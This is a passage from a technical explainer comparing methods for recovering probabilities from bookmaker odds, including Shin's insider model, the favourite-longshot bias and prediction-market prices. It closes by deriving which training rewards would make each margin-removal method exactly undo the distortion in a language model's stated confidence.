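The term zp comes from the insiders. In the race, it makes up 25% of the right-hand side for the favourite and 86% for the outsider, so the correction falls mainly on the outsider.

To find z, a program starts from zero and repeatedly calculates

z = [Σ√(z² + 4(1 − z)r²/B) − 2] / (n − 2)

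where the sum runs over all outcomes. For the race the first three rounds give 0.280, 0.198 and 0.184, and further rounds leave the third decimal unchanged. The probabilities are 0.672, 0.292 and 0.036. Taken literally, the model would have nearly a fifth of the bettors knowing the result in advance. But one can use the formula without believing that, and Goto and colleagues found no significant support for a link it led them to expect between smaller margins and less accurate odds.

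When an event has only two outcomes, the insiders make no difference to the answer. Subtracting the equation for one outcome from the equation for the other gives

(r₁² − r₂²) / B = z(p₁ − p₂) + (1 − z)(p₁² − p₂²)

Because r₁ + r₂ = B, the left side equals r₁ − r₂, and because p₁ + p₂ = 1, the right side equals p₁ − p₂. The two probabilities therefore differ by the same amount as the two inverse odds, as in the additive method. The two methods give the same probabilities even though they make quite different assumptions about the bookmaker. For odds of 1.16 and 5, both give 0.831 and 0.169, while the multiplicative method gives 0.812 and 0.188. The usual formula for z fails here because it divides by n − 2, which is zero, but the additive formula gives the probabilities directly.

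*A family of solutions related to Shin's model for probability forecasts* (Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan, 2025) derives closed-form variants that avoid the repeated rounds. The variant that Goto and colleagues tested calculates a separate z for each outcome, treating all the other outcomes as a single alternative. Because Shin's method is additive for two outcomes, this variant subtracts half the full margin from every inverse odds and then rescales the results to sum to 1. It makes sense only if every inverse odds is larger than half the margin, and the outsider's 0.10 is not.

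### The equal-profitability method

Goto and colleagues designed a method based on the uncertainty in each price. A proportion r estimated from n independent observations has a standard error (a measure of the estimate's typical error) of √(r(1 − r)/n). The method uses the number of bets on an outcome as n.

The number of bets comes from an assumption about the bookmaker's aim. If he wants the same profit whoever wins, the money staked on each outcome must be proportional to its inverse odds. Setting n equal to r reduces the standard error to √(1 − r). The method then lowers every inverse odds by the same number z of standard errors:

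p = r − z√(1 − r), with z = (B − 1) / Σ√(1 − r)

This z expresses how confident the bookmaker can be that a price is profitable, and is unrelated to Shin's insiders. The method makes that confidence equal for all outcomes.

For the race, the standard errors are 0.447, 0.775 and 0.949, so z is 0.30/2.170 = 0.138. The results are 0.738, 0.293 and −0.031. Because one of them is negative, the method replaces all three with the multiplicative answer of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. The outsider's negative result therefore lowers the favourite's probability by 12 points. This rarely happens with football odds, where Goto and colleagues could use the formula more than 99.9% of the time.

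The rationale is open to dispute. Whelan, in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, advises readers to ignore explanations of the margin that start from how much money was bet on each team, because bookmakers do not operate that way. The standard error also treats bets as independent observations of how often the outcome happens, although many bettors rely on the same news. The formula may still forecast well, but that would be weak evidence for the rationale.

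### How much the choice of method matters

The table shows the results of applying the six methods to the race and to the earlier football match, which had odds of 1.80, 3.60 and 4.50 and a booksum of 1.056. Each expected loss is the average amount a bettor would lose per unit staked on that horse if the method's probabilities were correct.

| Method | Race: probabilities | Race: expected losses | Football match: probabilities |
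|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.615, 0.308, 0.077 | 23%, 23%, 23% | 0.526, 0.263, 0.211 |
| Additive | 0.700, 0.300, 0.000 | 13%, 25%, 100% | 0.537, 0.259, 0.204 |
| Power | 0.716, 0.253, 0.032 | 11%, 37%, 68% | 0.537, 0.258, 0.204 |
| Odds-ratio | 0.681, 0.263, 0.056 | 15%, 34%, 44% | 0.533, 0.260, 0.207 |
| Shin | 0.672, 0.292, 0.036 | 16%, 27%, 64% | 0.534, 0.260, 0.205 |
| Equal-profitability | 0.615, 0.308, 0.077 (fallback) | 23%, 23%, 23% | 0.540, 0.258, 0.202 |

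All the methods except the multiplicative one assume a favourite-longshot bias, but the assumed strength differs between them. In the race, the favourite's probability ranges from 0.615 to 0.716 depending on the method, and the outsider's from 0 to 0.077. In the football match, the methods differ by at most 1.4 percentage points on any outcome.

The size of the margin explains most of this contrast. The methods were developed on booksums near 1.05 or 1.10, where a wrong assumption about which outcomes carry the margin makes little difference. The choice of method would matter far more at the average booksums of 2 to 3 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues obtained from language models.

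### Fitting an exponent to past results

A researcher who has past odds and results can estimate the strength of the bias instead of assuming it. Goto and colleagues do this with a regression that has a single parameter, β. It raises the inverse odds to the power β and divides by their new total:

p = r^β / Σr^β

This looks like the power method, but the exponent is chosen differently. The power method picks a new exponent for each match so that the probabilities sum to 1. The regression uses the single exponent β that makes the actual results across all of a bookmaker's matches most probable, and divides by the total so that each match's probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1 the formula is the multiplicative method. A β above 1 moves probability from longshots to favourites, so its value measures the favourite-longshot bias. When there are only two outcomes, β multiplies the log-odds given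 by the multiplicative method, which is the same stretching that improved the AI forecasts of Alur and colleagues.

The fitted exponents were 1.06 for the bookmaker Pinnacle, 1.08 for Bet365, 1.12 for both Bet&Win and William Hill, and 1.15 for Interwetten. Raising the football match's inverse odds to the power 1.08 gives 0.530, 0.251 and 0.197. These add up to 0.978, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.542, 0.256 and 0.202. For the race, an exponent of 1.15 gives 0.648, 0.292 and 0.059. This corrects the outsider's probability less than every bias-adjusting method in the table except the equal-profitability method's fallback.

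These estimates count against two of the simpler methods. The multiplicative method would be right if β were 1, but β was above 1 for all five bookmakers. The power method requires the powers to add up to 1 without the division, but their average total was between 0.95 and 0.98. The power method's exponents must therefore typically be smaller than the fitted ones, so it generally corrected the bias too little for these bookmakers.

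Goto and colleagues also compared their one-parameter regression with standard multinomial and ordered logistic regression, which fit more parameters. Their regression had the lowest error for every bookmaker.

### Comparisons on real odds

Researchers compare the methods by checking each one's probabilities against match results. Goto and colleagues use log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the result that occurred. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. Assigning a probability of one third to each of a football match's three possible results would always score 1.0986.

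| Log-loss | Multiplicative | Shin | Shin, closed form | Power | Equal-profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

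The multiplicative method was the worst for all five bookmakers. The power method was the best for Bet365 and William Hill, and the equal-profitability method was the best for the other three. Most of the differences were smaller than 0.001. The largest gap between the best and worst methods was 0.0013, for Interwetten. Where the equal-profitability method was the best, the gap between it and the second-best method was 0.00001 to 0.00006. With 90,014 matches, even gaps this small can be statistically significant.

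The gaps between the methods should be small at ordinary margins. If the power method's probabilities for the football match were exactly right, using the multiplicative ones instead would raise the average log-loss by only 0.00026, because the result is so uncertain.

The choice of method still matters for some purposes. Economists use implied probabilities to measure how uncertain a match was, for instance when studying what draws spectators. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) found that basic normalization gave biased probabilities. Its results also differed enough from those of regression models or Shin's method to lead to contradictory conclusions about outcome uncertainty.

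Earlier comparisons all show that the multiplicative method can usually be improved on, but they don't show which alternative is best. Vovk and Zhdanov compared it with the power method on 8,999 English football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. The power method had a lower total Brier score for all eight football and all four tennis bookmakers. The improvement was at most 5.84 on football totals of about 5,590 and 11.64 on tennis totals of about 3,950, which is about as large as the differences between bookmakers.

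*On determining probability forecasts from betting odds* (Štrumbelj, 2014) favoured Shin's method. According to *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, 2018), Shin's method gave the best results overall, ahead of basic normalization and regression. That ranking used the ranked probability score, which treats home win, draw and away win as an ordered scale and penalises a forecast more the further its probability lies from the actual result. In Goto and colleagues' later data, the power method had a slightly lower log-loss than Shin's original method for all five bookmakers.

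The ranking can also change with the sport. Matter of Stats found in *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* that the basic method was the best single choice for Australian football. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar argue in *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market* that a newer normalization aimed at matches with a heavy favourite takes more work without materially improving the predictions.

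### One method, two leagues

A method can also fit one league and fail in another. Koning and Zijm took Bet365's odds on home wins in 18 seasons of the top English and Spanish leagues, 6,840 matches each, and converted them with the multiplicative method and with Shin's. They then fitted a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of a home win = a + b × log-odds of the implied probability

If the implied probabilities are unbiased, a is 0 and b is 1. Koning and Zijm tested both conditions together. They also tried a flexible curve in place of the line, and added variables for the home team's recent form and whether the match was at a weekend. They rejected unbiasedness only when the p-value was below 0.01, meaning that a deviation at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the method were unbiased.

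In England, the simple line gave no reason to reject either method. With form and weekend included, the p-value was 0.007 for the multiplicative method and 0.035 for Shin's, so only the multiplicative method failed at the strict threshold used. Koning and Zijm conclude that Shin's probabilities are unbiased there, but both methods would have failed at the common threshold of 0.05.

In Spain the simple line had a = 0.115 and b = 1.094 for the multiplicative method, and a = 0.074 and b = 1.028 for Shin's. On these estimates, home teams with a 70% chance of winning according to the multiplicative method won about 74% of the time, and those with a 70% chance according to Shin's won about 72% of the time. The flexible curve fitted significantly better, and both methods failed when it was used. Home favourites won more often than either method implied, while the probabilities for unlikely home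 wins were about right.

Shin's method can't adjust for this difference between leagues. Its only free parameter, z, is calculated from the odds for a single match, so results in Spain can't influence it. A regression could learn a separate exponent for Spain, but that exponent would adjust the probabilities of both favourites and longshots, and the Spanish bias affected only favourites.

### Draws

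Draws pose a similar problem within a single match. Goto and colleagues added up each method's draw probabilities and compared the total with the actual number of draws. The multiplicative method's total did not differ significantly from that number for any of the five bookmakers. The methods that correct for the favourite-longshot bias tended to predict too few draws. The shortfall was significant for all five bookmakers with the closed-form version of Shin's method, for three with the power and equal-profitability methods, and for one with Shin's original method. The one-parameter regression predicted significantly too few draws for four.

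This is probably because bookmakers seldom make the draw the favourite, so these methods treat it as a longshot and lower its probability. In Egidi and colleagues' plots of ten seasons of Spanish football, Shin's method tended to give draws lower probabilities than the multiplicative method did. Goto and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for draws than for wins, which would make the correction too strong for draws. Koning and Zijm cite an earlier study of English football that found a reversed bias in draw odds.

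All of these methods use only the size of the inverse odds. If a draw and an away win both have inverse odds of 0.28, they get the same probability, even if the bookmaker treats draws differently. Goto and colleagues propose a second exponent for draws. The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 can determine only one exponent, so the other would have to be estimated from past results.

### Scores against results and scores against beliefs

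All these comparisons use only match results, and the best method for predicting results may be the wrong one for recovering a bookmaker's beliefs.

Suppose a bookmaker believes that the favourites in a group of two-outcome matches each have a 70% chance. He applies an equal 5% margin, which gives inverse odds of 0.735 and 0.315. These favourites actually win 72% of the time. The multiplicative method recovers his belief of 0.70 exactly. The one-parameter regression fits an exponent of about 1.11 and returns the win rate of 0.72.

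The regression's log-loss is lower by 0.0010, more than the gap between the best and worst methods for four of Goto and colleagues' five bookmakers. Ranking the methods by score would therefore place the one that corrected the bookmaker's mistake above the one that recovered his belief. The exponent would be the same if he had correctly believed 0.72 and put more of the margin on the outsider. An exponent above 1 therefore shows that the odds differ systematically from the results, but not whether the bookmaker's beliefs or his margin caused the difference.

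## Why can the same odds fit different beliefs?

A bookmaker quotes three odds on a football match, one for each outcome. The bookmaker's three probabilities sum to 1, so only two are free, and a margin-removal method adds a third unknown. The odds therefore give three equations in three unknowns. With n outcomes, there are n odds, n − 1 free probabilities and one margin parameter, so the number of equations always equals the number of unknowns.

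For this reason, every method that returns valid probabilities fits the odds perfectly. The multiplicative method gives the home win in the earlier match a probability of 0.526, and the power method gives it 0.537. Each method, run backwards with its own parameter, returns the odds of 1.80, 3.60 and 4.50 exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for one method over another.

### What many events can test

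More matches don't help if each one has its own margin parameter. A hundred football matches give 300 prices, but their 200 free probabilities and 100 parameters make 300 unknowns. If all the matches share one parameter, there are 201 unknowns, which leaves 99 equations to test the rule.

The test is how the booksum changes from match to match. Suppose a bookmaker gives two evenly matched teams inverse odds of 0.525 each, a booksum of 1.05, and then sets odds for a match he considers 90–10. The booksum stays at 1.050 if he keeps the same percentage margin, but falls to 1.024 if he keeps the same exponent and to 1.018 if he keeps the same odds ratio. A large set of odds can therefore provide evidence against a rule even without match results.

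Bookmakers also change their margins for other reasons. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) reports an average booksum of 1.048 in the English Premier League and 1.093 in Scottish League 2. A single parameter for both leagues would probably fit badly under any of these rules.

Even if a rule passes the test, we can't be sure what the bookmaker believes. Suppose two bookmakers, Smith and Jones, both quote inverse odds of 0.925 and 0.125. Smith believes the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 and adds 2.5 points to each. Jones believes they are 0.91 and 0.09 and adds 1.5 points to the favourite and 3.5 to the outsider. If Jones's beliefs are always slightly more extreme than Smith's and his margins always make up the difference, the two will quote the same odds on every two-team match. We can use match results to distinguish between them only if we assume that the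 bookmaker's beliefs are right on average.

Pooling also requires that the events share a parameter. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when each contract had equal weight. When the researchers grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Whether weighted by contract or by dollar, longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports.

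The bias may even change within one market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a theory by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which the bias depends on the balance between private information and noise. That balance shifts as news arrives, so a parameter fitted a week before an event might be wrong on the day it happens.

### Shin's insiders

Shin's conversion formula comes from an economic model, which Whelan sets out in detail. Bettors stake a total of $1, of which a fraction z comes from insiders. Each of the other bettors is certain that a particular competitor will win, and the share of them backing competitor i happens to equal its true probability pᵢ. If Oᵢ is the decimal odds on that competitor, the bookmaker's expected profit is

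1 − Σ[zpᵢOᵢ + (1 − z)pᵢ²Oᵢ]

The insiders back competitor i only when it will win, which happens with probability pᵢ, so they collect zpᵢOᵢ on average. The other bettors always stake (1 − z)pᵢ on it and collect with probability pᵢ, which produces the squared term.

These bettors accept any odds that would at least return their stake. Left alone, the bookmaker would offer odds of 1 on everything. Shin therefore put a cap on the booksum, which he explained as the result of firms bidding for a monopoly licence that goes to whoever offers the lowest booksum. Under the cap, the most profitable inverse odds are proportional to

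√(zp + (1 − z)p²)

Without insiders this expression equals p, so every bet carries the same percentage margin. With 5% insiders it is 0.902 for a 90% favourite and 0.120 for a 10% outsider. Relative to its probability, the outsider's price is then about 20% higher than the favourite's, which produces a favourite-longshot bias.

The odds alone don't determine z. The booksum gives the cap, which leaves n − 1 price ratios to determine n unknowns, the n − 1 probabilities and z. Shin supplied the missing equation by assuming that the bookmaker's expected profit is zero.

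Whelan argues that this assumption is false and that the estimate of z depends on it. In an even two-way event with no insiders and a booksum of 1.05, both sides have odds of 1.905. If bettors stake $1 in total and half of it wins, the bookmaker pays out 95.2 cents and keeps 4.8. The calculation doesn't allow for that profit, so it attributes the 4.8 cents to insiders. If a fraction z of the stakes always won, the payout would be $0.952(1 + z), which equals $1 when z is 0.05, so the calculation gives an estimate of 5% insiders even though there are none.

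Real bookmakers make gross profits. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported that it kept 10.7% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023.

Whelan then calculated z for 84,230 football matches and about 58,000 tennis matches. The average was 3.5% in football and 5.9% in tennis, and the correlation between z and the booksum was 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. An insider share that high is hard to reconcile with what successful gamblers earn. Someone who won every bet in the football data would have made an average return of 176% per bet, while the professional betting firm StarLizard reportedly aims for 1% to 3%.

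In practice, z is almost a restatement of the margin. Higher costs, weaker competition or more disagreement among bettors could all raise the booksum. Because z is calculated from the odds alone, it would rise in each case, even if insider betting had not increased. The interpretation of z as a measure of insider betting comes from the theory, and a good fit does not confirm it.

Attributing the bookmaker's margin to the wrong cause can also make the recovered probabilities wrong. Suppose that Shin's model is right except that there are no insiders and the bookmaker makes a profit. With the booksum capped at 1.05, he prices a 90–10 match at 0.945 and 0.105. Shin's conversion gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 and an estimate of 5.6% insiders. Dividing the prices by the booksum recovers 0.90 and 0.10 exactly.

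### Rival explanations of the favourite-longshot bias

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied all 6.4 million starts by horses in US races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, which pay a profit of at least 100 times the stake, lost about 61% of the money staked. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. The odds came from pari-mutuel pools, in which the track takes a cut of all the bets and divides the rest among the winners. No bookmaker set these odds, so the pattern must come from how bettors spread their money.

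Bettors may accept poor odds on longshots because they like risk or because they misjudge probabilities. Data Golf, a golf statistics site, estimates from Snowberg and Wolfers' chart that horses at 20/1 won about 3.7% of the time. A winning $1 bet at those odds returns $21, so bettors would break even if the horses won 4.8% of the time. Bettors might know the chance is 3.7% but enjoy long odds so much that they value the $21 as if it were $27. Or they might value money normally but think the chance is 4.8%.

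The same can be done at any odds, because some value for the prize would always make the bet look fair, and so would some misjudged probability. Snowberg and Wolfers call each theory "just-identified" on bets to win, meaning that it has exactly enough freedom to fit the data, so data on those bets can't refute it.

The bias can also arise when bettors are right on average but disagree with one another. Whelan models a profit-maximising bookmaker whose customers bet only if the odds look profitable to them. Suppose the favourite's true probability is 0.90 and bettors' estimates are spread evenly from 0.84 to 0.96. The most optimistic backer of the favourite overestimates its chance by 7%, while the most optimistic backer of the outsider overestimates its chance by 60%, at 0.16 instead of 0.10. The bookmaker can therefore offer much worse odds on the outsider. If handling each $1 bet costs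 him 2 cents, Whelan's formulas give inverse odds of 0.939 for the favourite and 0.128 for the outsider. Backers of the favourite then lose 4% of their stakes on average, and backers of the outsider lose 22%.

In this example, Shin's conversion gets the cause wrong, reporting 7.5% insiders when there are none, but it returns probabilities of 0.906 and 0.094, close to the true 0.90 and 0.10. The multiplicative method is less accurate, returning 0.880 and 0.120. Shin's formula does well because disagreement puts extra margin on the longshot, much as insiders would. Whelan (2025), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, finds that when ordinary bettors have realistic beliefs, adding a small fraction of insiders hardly changes the relative odds on favourites and longshots.

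Vovk and Zhdanov noted that an equal percentage margin must be small when one outcome is very likely, and Data Golf bases another explanation on this limit. In such a match, the bookmaker must either accept almost no margin on the outsider or set different percentages for different outcomes. Data Golf found that Pinnacle's prices for 27,150 football matches carried a margin of roughly 0.9 percentage points on each outcome, whatever its probability.

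If a bookmaker adds the same number of percentage points to every outcome's probability, as the additive method assumes, people who back longshots lose a larger percentage of their stakes on average. Data Golf therefore argues that lower returns on longshots don't show that anyone has misjudged a probability. This argument is persuasive for bookmakers but less so for the US races, because a pari-mutuel track takes the same share of the pool whichever horse wins.

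Nash (2018), in *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities*, shows that the bias can also arise from random noise in estimates that are correct on average, without insiders or any taste for risk. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket traders lost money on longshots at every level of experience, and also in markets without reported fees. This is evidence against explanations that rely only on novices or fees, but it doesn't identify a single cause.

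The cause may also depend on the type of bet. *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025) compares ordinary odds on a home win, draw or away win with Asian handicap odds, which give the weaker team a head start. For the same matches and bookmakers, the ordinary odds showed a substantial favourite-longshot bias and the handicap odds showed none. The bookmakers presumably had the same view of each match in both markets, so the difference probably comes from competition, customers and the design of the bets. A handicap also brings the two sides' chances of winning the bet closer together, which leaves fewer longshots to misprice.

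### How bets on combinations separated two explanations

Snowberg and Wolfers used bets on combinations of horses to test whether a taste for risk or misjudged probabilities better explains the odds. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names them in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. The two theories fit bets to win equally well, but they imply different prices for these combinations.

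Bets to win on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 both lose about 18%. Ignoring the track's cut, those odds imply chances of winning of 0.20 and 0.10. If bettors misjudge probabilities one step at a time, they should price an exacta by multiplying the chance that one horse wins by the chance that the other then comes second. Snowberg and Wolfers estimate the chance of coming second by treating the remaining horses as a new race. If the 4/1 horse wins, the other's chance is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, so the exacta has a probability of 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025, or odds of 39/1. In the reverse order, the probability is 0.10 × 0.20/0.90 = 0.022, or 44/1. The average odds in the data were also 39/1 and 44/1.

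If bettors instead like risk, only the size and true probability of the payout matter to them. An exacta at 39/1 should then lose as much as a horse at 39/1, which is much more than 18%. Bettors would have accepted shorter odds on the exacta than they did.

The table compares each theory's predictions with the actual prices. The error is the average gap as a percentage of the actual price.

| Bet | Error if bettors like risk | Error if they misjudge probabilities | How often misjudgment came closer |
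|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudgment theory explained all three types of bet better than the other theory did. This was still true when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chances of coming second from actual races instead of treating the remaining horses as a new race. But the misjudgment theory's errors were large, and neither theory explained exactas on long-odds horses well.

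The evidence favours a specific kind of misjudgement, in which bettors misjudge each step separately and combine the results. A bettor who misjudged the chance of the whole exacta as a single number would price it exactly as a risk-loving bettor would. Snowberg and Wolfers note that several other theories, including Shin's insiders, make the same predictions as a taste for risk if bettors treat the exacta as a single gamble, so the results count against those theories too.

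The test works because an exacta adds a price without adding new unknown probabilities. If the chances of winning determine the chances of coming second, the exacta's price depends on the same quantities as the odds to win. The odds on an unrelated race would add unknown probabilities of their own.

### The average belief behind a market price

The belief behind a prediction market's price usually means the traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price may only put bounds on this average. In his model, traders care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets that are unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader spends their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced.

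At a price of 0.33, $1 buys about three contracts that pay if the event happens, or one and a half that pay if it doesn't. There must be equal numbers of both, so the market balances when a third of the money is bet on the event. In general, the price π equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event's probability is above π.

Those traders' beliefs can lie anywhere from π to 1, and everyone else's can lie anywhere from 0 to π. The lowest possible average is π × π + (1 − π) × 0, and the highest is π × 1 + (1 − π) × π, so

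π² < average belief < 2π − π²

A price of 0.50 is compatible with any average belief between 0.25 and 0.75, while a price of 0.95 narrows the range to between 0.9025 and 0.9975.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft of Manski's paper, called the result something of a red herring. It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that the price predicts the event well, not that it equals the traders' average belief. This argument answers Manski only for readers who want a forecast of the event.

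The same difference in aims affects attempts to recover beliefs from odds. In *Estimating collective belief in fixed odds betting*, Chen, Li and Zeng (2011) estimated what bettors as a group believed about 2008 Olympic events. They assumed that bettors follow prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people overweight small probabilities. Their estimates predicted the events better than the bookmaker did, but accurate forecasts can still differ from what the bettors believed.

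Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, defended the link to average belief directly. They replaced Manski's traders with cautious ones who value money on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y(q − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales balance when the average gap is zero, so the price equals the average belief, provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. For other levels of caution, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the price would typically be within about one percentage point of the average if beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range.

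Wolfers and Zitzewitz also applied their models to the 2004 US presidential election. A contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55 on the eve of the vote, and polls suggested that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Manski's formula allows an average belief between 0.30 and 0.80. Under the assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average was between 0.542 and 0.586. Even when traders behaved as in Manski's model, it was between 0.571 and 0.586. The range was narrower mainly because they used the polls and assumed a smooth spread of beliefs, whereas Manski's extremes require traders to form two widely separated groups.

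Data on actual beliefs only partly support Wolfers and Zitzewitz. In a contest where about 1,320 people per game estimated the chances of American football teams, the average estimate was generally close to the prediction-market price. But the level of caution that best explained the prices was 5, on a scale where logarithmic traders score 1. In a survey about the stock market, where beliefs varied much more, the best value was 1 or 2. These estimates assume that the people who stated their beliefs held similar beliefs to the people who traded.

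## Under which training incentives would each margin method be exact?

A margin-removal method would recover a model's beliefs exactly if training had distorted the reports in the way the method assumes. The distortion depends on the reward, and for simple rewards it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Let c be the confidence a model states in an answer and p its belief that the answer is right. The reward is f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so the model expects to earn

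p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c)

At the report that makes this largest, the slope with respect to c is zero. Solving for the belief gives

p = g′(c) / [g′(c) − f′(c)]

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two rewards. The ordinary Brier reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Its slopes are 2(1 − c) and −2c, and the formula returns p = c. If the formula returns anything else, the reward distorts the report.

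The margin methods suit cases where we know the form of the reward but not the value of one of its parameters. We can then find that value from the booksum, provided that the model rated every option under the same reward and that its beliefs sum to 1. If we knew the reward completely, we could convert each report separately and would not need the booksum.

The algebra also assumes that training continued until the model gave the best possible reports. Because the reward depends on actual outcomes, the model's belief p would then equal the success rate on the training questions for each kind of answer the model can tell apart. The two could still differ on new kinds of question.

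### Rewards that the methods reverse

Take a question with four options, in which the model's beliefs are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

Suppose the reward is a Brier reward plus a bonus of b·c, which pays for high confidence whether or not the answer is right. This is a simple version of the bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. The expected reward is −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² + bc, which is largest at

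c = p + b/2

Every report is too high by half the bonus, b/2, so the booksum B of n options is 1 + nb/2. The additive method subtracts (B − 1)/n from each report, which is exactly b/2. With a bonus of 0.2, the four reports are 0.70, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. They total 1.40, so the additive method subtracts 0.10 from each.

The multiplicative method is exact when the reward is 2kc − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated probability and p is its underlying one. The expected reward is then 2kpc − c², which is largest at c = kp. The stated probabilities therefore sum to k, and dividing each by that booksum recovers p. A k above 1 increases the reward for confident right answers without increasing the penalty for confident wrong ones. With k = 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this reward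 in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, and its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

The odds-ratio method matches a reward that gives right answers more weight than wrong ones. If a right answer earns a·ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c), the best report satisfies

c/(1 − c) = a × p/(1 − p)

so the odds of the report are a times the odds of the belief. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved this for any smooth scoring rule that has the honest report as its only optimum. Their formula for undoing the weight is algebraically the same as the odds-ratio formula for betting odds.

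Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a reward of this type in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. The reward was 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one. If the two weights differed, the odds of the best report would be β₁/β₂ times the odds of the belief. With β₁ twice as large as β₂, a belief of 0.80 would become a report of 0.89.

For the power method to be exact, the developer would have to apply the Brier reward to c^k instead of the stated probability c. The model's expected reward is then highest when c^k equals its belief p, so raising c to the power k recovers p.

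Only the odds-ratio pairing comes from published work. The other three are original derivations, as is the step from Xuan and colleagues' reward to the ratio β₁/β₂.

The table applies each method to the reports that each reward would produce. The parameters are b = 0.2, k = 1.4, a = 1.92 and k = 1.43, each of which gives a booksum of 1.40. The last four columns show each method's recovered probability for the first option, for which the belief is 0.60.

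| Reward | Reports | Additive | Multiplicative | Odds-ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier plus bonus | 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2kc − c² or −c² | 0.84, 0.35, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.74* | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Weighted log | 0.74, 0.39, 0.18, 0.09 | 0.64* | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Brier on c^k | 0.70, 0.38, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

\* The method also gives a negative probability for the last option.

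The wrong method can give an answer anywhere from 0.50 to 0.76, and we can't tell from this one question's booksum which method to choose. The additive and power methods are nearly interchangeable here because the bonus and the Brier reward on c^k produce almost the same reports.

Comparing booksums across different kinds of questions can narrow the choice of method. With the bonus, the booksum would be 1.20 for two options and 1.80 for eight. With the multiplicative reward, it would be 1.40 for both. With the weighted log reward, it would be 1.56 for four options the model believed equally likely, but only 1.04 if the model gave one of them a probability of 0.97 and split the rest evenly among the other three. With the Brier reward on c^k, the booksums in those two cases would be 1.52 and 1.10.

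If a method converts reports with an increasing formula p = h(c), applying the Brier reward to h(c) makes the method exact. Such a reward can always be constructed, so it supports the method only if training uses it. A developer might well reward confidence by accident or weight right and wrong answers differently on purpose, but it is harder to see why one would apply the Brier reward to c^1.43.

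Plain right-or-wrong grading rewards every report equally, so both slopes are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Damani and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, and its stated confidence still rose to nearly 100%. An incentive to report high confidence cannot explain that rise, so none of the four rewards describes it.

### No counterpart to Shin's insiders

Ordinary post-training has no equivalent of Shin's insiders, who know the winner and bet accordingly. An automatic grader also has the right answer, but it applies the same formula to whatever confidence the model states and doesn't choose which reports to bet on. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to adjust its odds against an informed opponent.

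The mathematics also differs, because the expected training reward, p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c), is linear in p for any fixed report. The expected profit of Shin's bookmaker includes a p² term that comes from uninformed bettors, who have no equivalent in training. A developer could create real insiders by letting an opponent who knows the answers bet against the model at its stated probabilities, but that would be a different kind of training.

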